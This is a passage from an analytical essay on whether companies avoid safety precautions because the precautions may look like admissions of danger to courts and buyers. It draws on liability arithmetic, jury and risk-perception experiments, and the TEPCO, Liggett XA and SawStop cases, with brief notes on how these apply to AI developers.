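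| Measure | Liability saved | Cost of measure | Profit lost on sales | Company's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden safeguard | $0.6m | $0.2m | $0 | $0.4m |
| Visible safeguard | $0.6m | $0.2m | $0.5m | −$0.1m |
| Visible safeguard with safe harbour | $0.9m | $0.2m | $0.5m | $0.2m |
| Same, but safeguard costs $0.4m | $0.9m | $0.4m | $0.5m | $0 |
| Cosmetic measure with safe harbour | $0.6m | $0.05m | $0.5m | $0.05m |

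The last two rows show how a safe harbour can go wrong. If the safeguard costs $0.4m, the company only breaks even by adopting it, although society would still save $0.6m before counting lost sales. A cosmetic measure that costs $0.05m and prevents nothing is more profitable if it qualifies for the safe harbour. The example assumes that this measure alarms buyers just as much as the safeguard. The chance of an accident then stays at 2%, and victims' expected uncompensated harm rises from $0.8m to $1.4m.

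But the safe harbour also halves the company's reward for preventing accidents, from 60 to 30 cents per dollar of harm avoided. With these figures, the company does better with the real safeguard than with the cosmetic one only if the real one costs less than $0.35m. Lawmakers could exclude cosmetic measures, but they or a regulator would have to be able to recognise them.

### Whether society loses when sales fall

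The company loses $0.5m from the fall in sales, but the loss to society may be smaller. If the lost customers buy an equally good product from a competitor, most of the company's loss is the competitor's gain. But if the competitor has no safeguard, some of the danger may move with the customers.

If those customers buy nothing instead, the effect on society depends partly on what they believed before. Customers who already thought the chance of an accident was 2% should welcome a safeguard that halves it. If they leave because they now think the chance is 5%, they are mistaken, and society loses a useful purchase. But other customers may have thought the chance was 0.1% and leave because they now correctly put it at 1%, in which case leaving corrects their earlier overconfidence.

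Such a correction helps those buyers but doesn't always benefit society. Suppose the accident would hurt the product's own users and the harm is proportional to sales. With the safeguard in place, each $100 of sales carries $2 of expected harm, of which buyers bear $0.80. Someone who values a $100 product at $100.50 is then better off not buying it. But the product costs $50 to make, so if that person doesn't buy, society loses about $48 of value, even after subtracting the harm. If all $1m of lost sales were like this, society would lose nearly $0.5m from them, but the safeguard would still leave it about $0.3m better off overall. In a competitive market, where the price barely covers production and liability costs, society would also benefit if that person didn't buy.

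*Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010) describes a related result from Polinsky and Rogerson (1983). If a seller has monopoly power and buyers overestimate safety, a negligence rule can work better than strict liability. The monopoly price keeps sales too low, and under negligence buyers' misplaced confidence partly offsets this by leading them to buy more.

This is a weak argument for leaving buyers uninformed, because their mistakes also affect how careful companies are. In the survey's simplest model, buyers can see how careful a company is and pay less for a riskier product, so the company takes the right amount of care even without liability. Michael Spence showed in 1977 that this result fails in a competitive market if buyers misjudge safety. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* finds that even a small fraction of buyers who always assume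 a product is safe will raise the profits of both safe and dangerous products, and give companies less reason to disclose voluntarily.

### When every company has to take the precaution

A voluntary guard is evidence that a machine is dangerous, because makers of dangerous machines are more likely to fit one. Suppose half of all machines are dangerous, and that guards appear on 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the others. A buyer who sees a guard should then put the chance that the machine is dangerous at 80%. If the law requires a guard on every machine, seeing one leaves the chance at 50%. The guard is then no longer evidence of what the maker's engineers believed, so a jury should also infer less from it.

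In the worked example, a uniform requirement to buy the safeguard could remove the $0.5m loss from falling sales. The company would then gain $0.4m from the safeguard while still paying for 60% of any harm. That is better than the safe harbour for both the company and injured people, at least if the safeguard suits every company required to buy it. Some companies' products may already be so safe that the safeguard would waste money.

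Companies may even want such rules. In Daughety and Reinganum's draft, a company that has not yet started its research would prefer a minimum safety standard if a safer product saves more in liability than it adds in production costs. Because very dangerous products are possible, makers of safer ones have to cut their prices further to stand out. A standard that removes the worst products reduces the need for these cuts.

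A uniform requirement can still make buyers think a whole category of products is dangerous, and every maker may then lose sales to other kinds of products. The requirement also covers only what regulators specify. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers had to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and that mattress makers had to test fire resistance for 30 minutes but not for longer. A maker that goes beyond the requirement is again making a voluntary choice, from which buyers and courts can draw conclusions.

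It also matters whether the duty applies to every product or only to those that prove dangerous. If every AI developer has to publish a system card, people learn almost nothing about a particular model from seeing that it has one. But if a rule requires stronger safeguards only above a capability threshold, those safeguards show that the model has crossed it.

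## Experiments on how jurors and consumers read precautions

The worked example used an invented figure, a 2% fall in sales when buyers noticed a safeguard. Experiments can test whether people react this way. Researchers usually give similar people different versions of the same story, with and without a precaution, and compare their judgements. Mock jurors find defendants liable more often when they learn about a later repair. The public's reaction is less consistent. Early studies found that precautions against mobile-phone radiation made people more worried, but two large recent studies found little sign of this.

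### How a later repair affects a verdict

Chao and Santos recruited more than 1,700 mock jurors online and showed them a narrated trial presentation that lasted about 16 minutes. In one case, a woman who had fallen down a steep staircase in her apartment building was suing the landlord for negligence. In the other, an injured snowboarder claimed that the board's design was defective. Some jurors learned that the landlord had later added a landing to the stairs, or that the manufacturer had later made a safer board.

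In both cases, the plaintiff won more often when jurors knew about the repair, and the effect was larger for the staircase. This is what a worried company would expect, but the experiments may overstate the effect because the repair also contradicted what the defendant had told the jury. The landlord had argued that making the stairs safer was not feasible, and the manufacturer had argued that its board was as safe as it could be while still letting customers choose their own bindings. The effect might have been smaller for a defendant who conceded that a safer design was feasible, as Rule 407 encourages.

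Surprisingly, Chao reports that jurors in the snowboard case who knew about the redesign awarded less, $259,000 instead of $310,000. Contributory negligence, meaning the plaintiff's own carelessness, rose from 31% to 46%. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.076 and 0.11, above the usual 0.05 threshold), but the fall in what the plaintiff would actually receive, which combines the two, was significant (*p* = 0.04). Chao suggests that the redesign made the manufacturer look less blameworthy.

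A change in which jurors set damages could also explain the lower average award. Jurors set damages only if they had already found the manufacturer liable. News of the redesign probably persuaded some doubtful jurors to find it liable, and these jurors may award less and blame the plaintiff more. The average would then fall even if nobody thought better of the manufacturer.

The plaintiff was more likely to win but received lower damages, and Chao and Santos found no significant difference in the expected value of the snowboard case, which takes both into account. A company deciding whether to redesign a product should care more about expected value than about the win rate alone. *If It Ain't Broke, and You Fix It, Take Care*, a note on the study by the law firm Holland & Hart, suggests that a defendant likely to be found liable anyway may want the jury to hear about the repair.

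### Whether people can disregard a repair

In 1994 Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos tested whether judges and potential jurors can disregard evidence of safety improvements made after an injury. Participants read a product liability case. Some read a version with nothing prejudicial in it. Others read that the defendant had improved safety after the injury, and were told either that this evidence was admissible or that they had to disregard it. According to *Pretrial Publicity and Civil Cases* (Bornstein, Whisenhunt and colleagues, 2002), both judges and jurors who had seen the evidence found the defendant liable more often, whether or not they had been told to disregard it.

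Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, add that the evidence influenced judges about as much as it influenced laypeople. This counts against the idea that English courts have less need to exclude evidence of repairs because judges usually decide injury claims without a jury. But the experiment may have exaggerated the effect. The judges read that another judge had excluded the evidence, whereas they would normally exclude it themselves, and people sometimes resist being told what to ignore.

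Instructions to jurors help a little. In Chao and Santos's snowboard case, telling jurors to consider the repair for one purpose but not another had no visible effect. Explaining the reason for the instruction seemed to help in both the snowboard and staircase cases, but the improvement was statistically significant only for the staircase.

They told jurors that the rule exists to encourage people to fix problems. Jurors might find it easier to act on the drafters' other reason, that a repair is weak evidence of fault. Wistrich and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which students judged a weak murder case. The share who voted to convict was 24% without a recording of incriminating statements and 79% with it. When the judge told students to disregard the recording because the police had made it without a warrant, 55% still voted to convict. When the judge said it was too inaudible to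 understand, 24% did. Other studies have had mixed results on whether explanations help, and in some an order to disregard evidence made it more influential.

Jurors may also hear about a precaution before the trial, for example when a company publicly announces a recall or restricts a product, and Rule 407 can't protect the company from that. Bornstein and colleagues gave 72 students a newspaper article and then a summary of a lawsuit against a chemical company. Of those who read a neutral article, 46% found the company liable, compared with 75% of those who read a hostile one. In a second experiment, a warning from the judge did not reduce this kind of bias. The hostile article mentioned earlier lawsuits and an alleged cover-up, so it was much more damaging than news of a safeguard would be.

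### Companies that weigh the cost of safety

The economist W. Kip Viscusi examined how jurors treat a company that considers a precaution and decides against it. In his experiment, reported in *Corporate Risk Analysis* in 2000, almost 500 people eligible for jury service read about a car maker that decided against redesigning an electrical system, although the change would have prevented ten expected deaths. The redesign would have cost $40m, or $400 per vehicle and $4m per life saved. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and participants decided whether to add punitive damages.

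The versions differed mainly in whether the company had compared the cost of the change with the value of the lives it would save. *Punitive Damages* (Viscusi, 2002) describes a follow-up with 206 people that tried two ways of making the comparison look better. The results in the table come from Viscusi's (2015) summary in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*.

| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
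|---|---|---|
| No analysis; believed the risk was not significant | 85% | $1m |
| Analysis that valued each life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5m |
| Analysis that valued each life at $3m, the safety regulator's figure | No lower | $10m |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that the company never used | 89% | $3m |
| Analysis, with an explanation that similar ones had led to safety improvements | 76% | $1m |

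The company that valued lives most highly received the largest penalty. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to base an estimate on a number one has just seen. Jurors who want a company to take safety more seriously may feel they have to name a figure higher than the $3m at which it already valued a life.

Anchoring may not fully explain these results. The company that did no analysis thought the risk was insignificant, while the others had estimated how many people would die and gone ahead anyway. Punitive damages usually depend on such knowledge, so participants may have been applying the law more or less correctly when they punished those companies more. But this doesn't explain why the award rose from $3.5m to $10m, because the companies in those two cases had the same knowledge.

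The explanation in the last row brought the median award back to $1m. The share of participants willing to punish the company at all also fell, from 85% to 76%, but only about 100 people read that version, so the fall could be chance. Robert MacCoun, who replied to Viscusi in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, thought the original finding unsurprising after the outcry over the Ford Pinto. Ford had decided against making an $11 safety change to that car.

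Every company in the table left the precaution out, so the results don't show that jurors punish a company for being careful. The companies also all changed their later designs after the case, so the experiment can't show whether doing so helped or hurt them. The results do give companies a reason to avoid writing such analyses, or to act on them once written. An AI developer that finds a dangerous ability would be much like the car maker if it calculated that a safeguard would cost too much and released the model anyway, but not if it restricted the model.

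Real juries have reacted similarly. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8bn in punitive damages against General Motors (GM) after passengers in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu suffered severe burns. Viscusi attributes the award partly to GM's analysis of fire risks and design costs. The plaintiffs said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car, while GM's figures implied a benefit of only about $2.20 per new car. Viscusi puts the benefit at $77, using the value of life that economists were using at the time of the trial. The jurors may therefore have been angry about the analysis, or may have correctly concluded that GM should have moved the tank. The experiments help separate these explanations because they change only the analysis and keep the decision the same.

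In another case, a jury awarded $250m in punitive damages against Chrysler over a rear-door latch on a minivan. A new part would have cost 50 cents per vehicle. The plaintiffs' lawyers alleged that executives had decided against "acknowledging the problem and fixing it" because bad publicity and lost sales would cost more than the lawsuits. Chrysler maintained that the latch posed no significant risk. The case shows that lawyers can use a company's fear of seeming to admit a danger as evidence against it.

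### Precautions against mobile-phone radiation

Most of the experiments on the public concern the electromagnetic fields from mobile phones and their base stations. These fields have no established health effects within the legal limits, although some uncertainty remains. They make a good test because, if a precaution alarms people, there is no accident that could explain the alarm instead.

For *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (2005), Wiedemann and Schütz gave 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck a short text in October 2003 about "electrosmog" and an international commission's view that current exposure limits were adequate. Some participants read only this text, while others also read about one precaution: the commission's advice to keep exposure as low as possible, local demands to keep base stations away from schools and hospitals, or Switzerland's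 decision to make its limits ten times stricter in places where people spend long periods. Everyone then rated how threatened they felt on a scale from 1 to 7.

All three groups that read about a precaution felt more threatened, on average, than the group that did not (*p* = 0.009 for the overall difference), although the result for the commission's advice was only marginally significant. The effect was small. Based on the published test statistics, the choice of text accounted for about 5% of the variation in people's ratings. Half of the texts also mentioned that some scientists doubted whether current protection was sufficient, but this made no detectable difference. People apparently took more notice of what authorities did, or what communities wanted authorities to do, than of a general statement about scientific doubt.

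In a second experiment, 84 people read the basic text with or without a sentence about involving residents in deciding where to put base stations. The sentence did not significantly change how threatened they felt, but it lowered their trust that the authorities were protecting public health (*p* = 0.021).

Later research made the effect look weaker. *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2020 review by Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann. The review found that precautionary advice slightly increased the perceived risk of phones and base stations, but had no significant effect on the perceived risk of electromagnetic fields in general. The results for trust were inconsistent. Part of the increase in perceived risk may come from drawing attention to the subject. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic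 fields trigger nocebo responses?* mentions a study in which brochures about the fields tended to raise perceived risk whether or not they contained precautions.

Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues then ran two experiments in Germany and Greece in March and April 2024, with much larger and more varied samples. Participants read basic information about the fields, and some also read advice on reducing their exposure when using a phone. In one experiment, with 1,448 people, the advice raised only one measure of perceived risk, and only in Germany.

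The other experiment had 2,169 participants. Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026), in *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, report that simple advice increased the perceived risk of using a phone without precautions, but not of using one while following the advice. It did not make people feel more worried or trust the authorities less.

This last result is a sensible inference from the advice, because learning that a headset reduces exposure gives someone a reason to think that going without one is worse. If buyers reason the same way about machines, a new guard will make them think worse of unguarded machines without putting them off the guarded one. That would hurt competitors that have no guard, and it could also hurt a maker that still has unguarded machines to sell.

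### When a precaution alarms people

Who takes the precaution may best explain why the early and recent results differ. Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues note that studies of brief messages or of measures taken by institutions, such as stricter limits, often found increases in perceived risk. Studies of advice that people can follow themselves have had more mixed results, perhaps because such advice also gives people a feeling of control. A company's safeguard is more like a stricter limit than like advice to use a headset, so the 2005 experiment may be the better guide to how buyers would see it. But the experiments also used different samples and took place about twenty years apart, so nobody can tell from them how much the source of the precaution matters by itself.

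Contradictory messages may also play a part. People in the Innsbruck study read that the limits were adequate but that the commission "nevertheless" recommended precautions. Earlier interviews in Britain had found that people can see this combination as inconsistent. Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues therefore explained to one group that prevention deals with a known danger and precaution with a possible one. They expected the explanation to reassure people, but it raised perceived risk above the level produced by basic information alone. People may therefore not believe a company that describes a safeguard as "purely precautionary".

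It is less clear whether precautions mainly worry people who had not thought about the hazard before. Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues tested a related question, whether precautions had a stronger effect on people who found the subject less relevant to their lives, and did not find that they did. This doesn't settle the question, because people can know about a hazard without caring much about it, and most people in both countries already owned a phone. A better test would use a danger that many participants had never heard of.

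Greece has stricter exposure limits than international bodies recommend, and Greek participants were more worried and less trusting than German ones. This could be because strict precautions cause alarm or, just as easily, because governments adopt strict limits when people are already alarmed.

Buyers may also care whether a precaution leaves any danger behind. Viscusi describes studies of toilet cleaner and pesticide in which consumers would pay far more to reduce a risk from 5 in 10,000 to zero than for much larger reductions that left some risk. A company may therefore gain sales by advertising that it has eliminated a hazard, but advertising that it has halved one may mainly remind buyers that the hazard exists. Most safeguards on AI models reduce risk without eliminating it, because determined users can sometimes get around them.

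The phone experiments measured people's reactions minutes after they read the text, so the results can't show whether the alarm fades or whether people later remember the precaution as a sign that somebody was careful. When people buy a product weeks after seeing a warning, their delayed reaction may matter more than their immediate one.

### From mock verdicts to company decisions

Mock jurors differ from real ones in ways that could make the effect of a repair either larger or smaller. The snowboard and staircase jurors saw about 15 minutes of evidence and gave individual verdicts, with no real money at stake. Real jurors deliberate, and Wistrich and colleagues cite studies in which deliberation helped people disregard inadmissible evidence, and one in which it made them worse at this. They also argue that judges decide about seven times as many cases as juries do, by ruling on motions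 that end cases early. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* compared state judges with laypeople and found that the judges made fewer errors about risk. Experiments on jurors may therefore be a poor guide to how the average lawsuit ends, although companies also settle cases according to what they think a jury would do.

We can infer even less from the studies about corporate buyers. A student who has just read a paragraph about electrosmog has little reason to look further, but a hospital or bank choosing an AI model can read the system card, question the developer and compare rival products. Its staff may already assume that every powerful model has dangerous abilities, so a developer that declares a danger and a matching safeguard could look more honest than the rest. But they might still reject that developer's model because they would have to justify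 the choice to their own lawyers if something went wrong.

Experiments on jurors and the public also do not show what executives do. Viscusi argues that American car makers stopped analysing safety in writing because of large verdicts. The major companies had produced detailed studies of costs and risks in the 1970s and 1980s. In 2014, GM recalled cars with a faulty ignition switch that had caused at least 13 deaths. By then, its staff had instructions to avoid words such as "defect", and Viscusi could find no recent risk analyses. This is suggestive, but a badly run company might neglect such analyses even if it did not fear juries, and an outsider might fail to find documents that exist.

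GM's behaviour also fits a fear of written records better than a fear of precautions, although a fear of records can also prevent precautions if engineers can't discuss a fault plainly enough to get it fixed. To test the fear of precautions directly, researchers would have to offer managers the same safeguard at the same price and vary only whether outsiders could see it.

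## Company records from nuclear power, cigarettes, table saws and aircraft

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but a company's own papers sometimes show why its managers left a precaution out. Of the companies discussed here, TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant, has said most plainly that it feared precautions would look like an admission of danger. At the cigarette maker Liggett, the same fear appears in a lawyer's memo. For table saws, the evidence is mostly an inventor's allegation, and Boeing's records on the 737 MAX point mainly to a different motive.

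### TEPCO before the Fukushima accident

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami disabled almost all the safety equipment at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactor cores melted. In 2002 TEPCO, the plant's operator, had finished a set of measures against severe accidents, meaning those that damage the core. The measures included vents for the containment vessels and power connections between reactors. TEPCO added no more after that.

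In October 2012 an internal task force at TEPCO listed six reasons why the company had not taken further safety measures. Managers thought a severe accident in Japan was very unlikely. They worried about lawsuits if the company admitted that further measures were necessary. They also worried that new measures would alarm the public and the towns near the plants, and strengthen the anti-nuclear movement. There was a "latent fear" of having to shut plants down until the measures were in place. The other two reasons were that staff spent too much time producing quality-assurance documents and were not good at proposing improvements that the company could make quickly.

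Three of the six are fears that courts, the public and regulators, respectively, would infer danger. The task force found that the same fear kept the company silent about its tsunami research, because staff expected disclosing the studies to lead to an immediate shutdown. It proposed asking for a new legal framework to address the fear of lawsuits, and communicating better about risk to address public anxiety.

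The task force's interim report two months later, TEPCO's *Reassessment of Fukushima Nuclear Accident and Outline of Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2012), was vaguer. Its list of reasons for the weak severe-accident measures doesn't mention lawsuits. It says only that the company would have found it hard to describe its plants as completely safe while recognising that they needed more protection. It says the root cause was a "fixed idea" that a total loss of power was unlikely and further improvements therefore unnecessary.

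The final version, TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013), also mentions lawsuits and explains what kind concerned the company. Opponents of nuclear power had sued to cancel the government permit for Ikata, another utility's plant. With that case in mind, the Federation of Electric Power Companies, which included TEPCO, strongly opposed a government plan to make severe-accident measures compulsory. It feared that new requirements would hurt the industry in court and that regulators would demand measures that weren't worth their cost.

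So TEPCO feared that an admission could lead to a utility losing its right to run a plant, whereas the machine maker feared paying more to people already injured. A rule like Rule 407 would not have helped, because nobody had yet been hurt and the courts were being asked whether the plants should operate at all. Making the measures compulsory for everyone would not have removed the inference of danger either, since a new requirement could have suggested that every existing plant was not safe enough.

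The final report gives plenty of evidence for other explanations. In December 1999, water flooded three buildings at Le Blayais, a French nuclear plant, and caused a loss of power. TEPCO's staff studied what had caused the accident but paid little attention to how easily a flood could disable a plant. TEPCO attributes this to worries about cost, extra work, public unease, a long shutdown and the permit litigation, and to a sense that safety measures were unnecessary. Meanwhile, management had put much of the budget into keeping the reactors running for as much of the year as possible.

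Cost and doubts about the tsunami risk seem enough to explain why TEPCO built no sea wall at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The plant's design assumed a tsunami of at most 5.7 metres. In 2008 the company calculated a maximum of 15.7 metres, based on a government body's view of where earthquakes could occur. A protective embankment would have cost tens of billions of yen, and managers doubted the calculation. In June 2009 they asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review its assumptions. They did not announce the calculation's result.

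These explanations work less well for cheap precautions. TEPCO concluded that waterproofing the battery rooms or preparing back-up power might have prevented the worst of the release. Its facility designers had assumed that acknowledging the need for any tsunami measure would imply that the plant was currently unsafe, and that communities and regulators would then demand excessive measures. That belief could well have been decisive for measures that cost little. But TEPCO also blamed the designers for thinking only about keeping the water out. If they never thought of waterproofing the battery rooms, fear of admitting danger was not what stopped them.

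TEPCO wrote all this under pressure. Critics had dismissed its June 2012 investigation as self-justification, and an outside committee was supervising the new one. The company had reasons to sound contrite, but it is hard to see what it gained by confessing that it had kept quiet about risks for fear of the consequences. The confession therefore establishes the motive about as well as a company's own statement can, but not how much the motive contributed. TEPCO itself gave more weight to the belief that a severe accident would not happen.

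### Liggett's XA cigarette

In 1953 researchers reported that painting cigarette tar on the skin of mice produced tumours. Most of the industry belittled the study. Liggett, then one of the larger American cigarette makers, secretly hired the consulting firm Arthur D. Little to repeat it and look for a remedy. After testing more than 200 additives, the project's researchers found that magnesium nitrate and a trace of the metal palladium would destroy a group of cancer-causing compounds in the smoke. The company called the project XA.

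In a memo, Liggett's lawyers reported that the treatment had cut cancerous tumours in mice by up to 100% and non-cancerous ones by up to 88%, and predicted "major health benefits". Democratic staff of the House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight made the memo public in *Secret Attorney-Client Documents Are Evidence of Potential Crimes or Fraud* (1997). The title shows that the staff were critical of the industry, but the documents they quote are Liggett's own. The results on mouse skin might not carry over to human lungs, and XA did nothing about heart disease or emphysema.

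Liggett badly needed a new product. *Trial May Shed Light On Demise Of 'Safer' Cigarette* (Los Angeles Times, 1998) reports that the company's market share had fallen from more than 20% to under 3%, and that it thought XA could quickly win 2% of the market, or about 12 billion cigarettes a year. Liggett bought large stocks of palladium, and when one load arrived during a strike, the drums went late at night to the home of J. Bowen Ross, a company patent lawyer, who kept them in the basement.

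Joseph Greer, the general counsel of Liggett's tobacco business, was the project's main opponent. Liggett had always denied in court that the mouse tests were relevant to people, but XA's advantage depended entirely on those tests. Greer argued in a 1977 memo that selling XA would mean "taking enormous risks" in lawsuits and government actions. The Committee on Government Reform and Oversight staff quote advice that the cigarette might set off a wave of lawsuits ending in "infinite liability".

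This worry was reasonable. Liggett was in roughly the same position as the machine maker with many old machines in use and few future sales. It had sold cigarettes to a fifth of the market for years, and those smokers could still fall ill. Its current customers, whom XA might have protected, were a much smaller group.

Greer required a lawyer to attend every XA meeting and had the law department collect all the notes, so that Liggett could claim attorney-client privilege, the right to keep legal advice out of court. Ross recalled that Greer ordered officials to ignore a deadline for a small patent fee and relented only when Ross warned that shareholders might sue. In October 1978 two of the project's scientists were about to announce the results at a cancer congress in Buenos Aires when Greer telephoned to stop them. Lawrence Meyer, an outside lawyer for Liggett, later said through his own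 lawyer that Greer thought publicity would make it impossible to abandon the project.

When Liggett patented the treatment, several news stories suggested that the company had acknowledged that cigarettes cause cancer, the Los Angeles Times reported in *New Tobacco Records* (1988). This was the conclusion Greer had feared. Liggett quickly denied it in a press release. Its president, Kinsley Dey, later testified that the research had nothing to do with human health and was meant only to reduce tumours on the backs of mice. The opposing lawyer asked him whether Liggett had spent all that money for that purpose.

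That exchange came from a deposition (sworn testimony taken before trial) in *Cipollone*, a lawsuit over the lung cancer death of Rose Cipollone, who had smoked for 40 years. James Mold, who had been Liggett's assistant research director, blamed the lawyers for stopping XA. Mold testified that they felt selling it "would seriously indict them for having sold other types of cigarettes". A Liggett spokesman described Mold as obsessed with the project and bitter about missing a promotion. The spokesman also said that health officials had given no encouragement and had criticised the idea of adding a heavy metal to tobacco.

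Later evidence supports Mold's account of what the lawyers thought. Ross's notes from more than 100 meetings describe two dangers. XA could increase liability for existing products, but withholding it could bring accusations of conspiracy and of wasting an asset "to public good". Neither Greer's memo nor the notes show that XA would have gone on sale if the lawyers had stayed silent.

The evidence of pressure from competitors is weaker. In 1997 Liggett settled with Washington and other states and agreed to help them against the rest of the industry, which freed Meyer to testify the following year. According to Meyer, Greer said that a lawyer for Brown & Williamson, a larger competitor, had warned that Liggett would lose its place in the industry's joint legal defence if it went ahead (Seattle Times, *Ex-Tobacco Lawyer Testifies For State About Research*, 1998). Meyer sometimes seemed unsure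 about calling this a threat, and Greer had been dead for 13 years when Meyer testified. Mold claimed Dey had told him that a Philip Morris executive promised retribution, which Dey denied. SourceWatch's *Project XA* summarises the US government's later allegation that Brown & Williamson threatened Liggett's "very existence" because selling XA would amount to an admission against every cigarette company.

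The alleged pressure makes sense, although nobody has proved all of it. A safer cigarette from one company would help people who were suing the others, just as the working radios on other tugs helped establish the owner's negligence in *The T.J. Hooper*. Competitors therefore had a reason to care about Liggett's precaution apart from losing customers.

### Was liability the real obstacle?

Liggett also faced a marketing problem. Telling smokers that XA was safer risked trouble with the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, but without that claim smokers had little reason to buy it. The Los Angeles Times called this "less a reason than an excuse". That judgment may be too hasty, since the marketing problem was hard to separate from the risk of admitting that older cigarettes were harmful. Givelber (2005) points out in *Pure Smoke*, a study of the industry's documents, that a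 company could not claim a new cigarette was better for smokers' health while insisting that the old ones did no harm.

Givelber writes that companies also worried that promoting one brand as healthier might lead customers to see their usual brand as unhealthy and smoke less. Legal protection from lawsuits would not have removed this fear that customers would infer danger. Companies also feared that health claims would bring cigarettes under regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Givelber concludes that liability significantly influenced the companies' behavior, but that regulation, marketing and opposition from public-health groups may have mattered more to what happened to safer cigarettes.

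The history of Premier, an R.J. Reynolds product that heated tobacco instead of burning it, supports this caution. In 1987 a lawyer at the industry's leading defence firm warned that Premier undercut the argument that no alternative cigarette design existed. Reynolds went ahead, with legal arguments ready for why being able to make Premier did not put it at fault for not doing so earlier. The product failed in test markets and Reynolds withdrew it. So a company in the same industry launched its safer cigarette despite having much the same fear on paper.

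The fear did affect how Reynolds planned to sell Premier. According to SourceWatch, the company told the FDA that it would make no health claims, because calling one cigarette safer would be "an indictment of the tobacco industry". In effect, Reynolds was taking a precaution without telling customers what it was for.

Fear of making an admission also discouraged research. At a 1966 conference at American Tobacco, a company lawyer warned that if the company's scientists ran their own mouse-painting tests, opponents would call this an "admission" that such tests meant something. Givelber reports two explanations for why Reynolds closed its animal laboratory in 1970. One of its scientists said the company did not want to collect damaging information, while company officials said an industry research council could do the work more efficiently. If the scientist was right, the case resembles the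 models in which a company avoids a test because the result could be used against it.

Liggett tried to license XA to cigarette makers in France, Austria, Germany and Russia, hoping to sell it in the United States if it succeeded abroad. None of them wanted it. Mold thought the obvious question was why Liggett would not make such a good product itself. In 2001 Vector Tobacco, a sister company of Liggett, began selling a palladium-treated cigarette called Omni in the United States, but it sold poorly. XA might have failed too, although smokers in 1979 had fewer reasons to distrust claims that a cigarette was safer.

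Even so, XA is probably the best example here of fear of an admission changing a decision. Liggett had already paid for most of the research, bought the palladium and expected the product to rescue the company, so development costs and doubts about the results don't explain much. The lawyers' opposition to XA over liability is well documented. It was likely the main reason XA never reached American smokers, but the evidence for that is partly testimony from people who had wanted the product to succeed.

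### SawStop and the table-saw makers

Table saws cause thousands of finger amputations a year in the United States. In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer trained as a physicist, invented a way to prevent most of them. His saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade. Skin conducts electricity far better than dry wood, so touching the blade changes the signal, which triggers a spring that drives an aluminium block into the teeth. The blade stops within about five milliseconds, and the user usually gets only a nick.

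Gass began offering the brake to the major manufacturers in 2000. Ryobi nearly licensed it, but the deal fell through, and Gass's company, SawStop, began selling its own saws in 2004. Gass has long argued that the manufacturers feared liability for saws without the brake, because once one of them adopted it, anyone who lost a finger on an ordinary saw could cite this as evidence that a safer design was possible.

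The manufacturers gave more ordinary reasons. They said the brake would add a lot to the price of a cheap saw and could fire by mistake, for example in very wet wood. Each firing uses up a cartridge and usually ruins the blade. They also objected to the royalties Gass had sought, which were as high as 8%. These objections are at least plausible for saws under $200, whose buyers have shown that they care about price.

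In *SD3 v. Black & Decker*, SawStop alleged that manufacturers had agreed at a trade association meeting in October 2001 to boycott its technology, so that none of them would expose the others to liability. A federal judge dismissed the case, but in 2015 the Fourth Circuit revived the boycott claim against several of the companies by two votes to one. Courts must assume at that stage that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the decision means only that the allegation was plausible. The courts later held that SawStop had sued too late, and the Fourth Circuit confirmed this in 2018. No court has decided whether the manufacturers made such an agreement.

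The claim of an agreement is important to SawStop's theory because refusing the brake protects a manufacturer from this kind of evidence only if its competitors refuse too. If one of them is likely to adopt it, the others are better off adopting it as well, at least for future injuries. From 2004 this protection was largely gone, because plaintiffs could point to SawStop's own saws, yet most manufacturers still did not adopt a brake. They may have worried about the millions of older saws they had sold, but cost and patents explain their behaviour in these years better than fear of an admission does.

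Leaving out the brake could also be expensive. Carlos Osorio badly injured a hand on a Ryobi saw in 2005 and sued One World Technologies, the company behind it. Gass testified about the brake, and a Massachusetts jury awarded $1.5m. The company argued that Osorio's theory would make nearly every table saw on the market defective, and that the brake would make a cheap, portable saw much heavier and more expensive. In *Osorio v. One World Technologies* (2011), the First Circuit upheld the verdict, ruling that it was for the jury to weigh those drawbacks against the added safety. An Illinois jury found for Ryobi in a similar case, but an appeals court ordered a new trial in 2013. A manufacturer could reasonably have expected to win some of these suits and lose others.

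Bosch eventually brought out a saw with its own finger-saving system, which lowered the blade instead of jamming it. SawStop complained that Bosch had infringed its patents and won an order in 2017 that kept the saw out of the United States. So at least one large manufacturer was willing to sell such a saw despite whatever that implied about its other saws.

Gass had asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal regulator, for a mandatory standard in 2003. The commission proposed one in 2017 and revised it in 2023. Saws would have had to limit the cut to 3.5 millimetres when a probe representing a finger touched the blade. In 2024 SawStop offered to give up a key patent if the rule took effect, but the commission has not finalized it, and manufacturers can still sell saws without a brake. Because the rule would have applied to every manufacturer, adding a brake would have revealed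 much less about the danger of any one company's saws. The industry still opposed the rule, citing cost and the monopoly it could give SawStop, which again suggests that these reasons were not just a pretext.

### Boeing and simulator training

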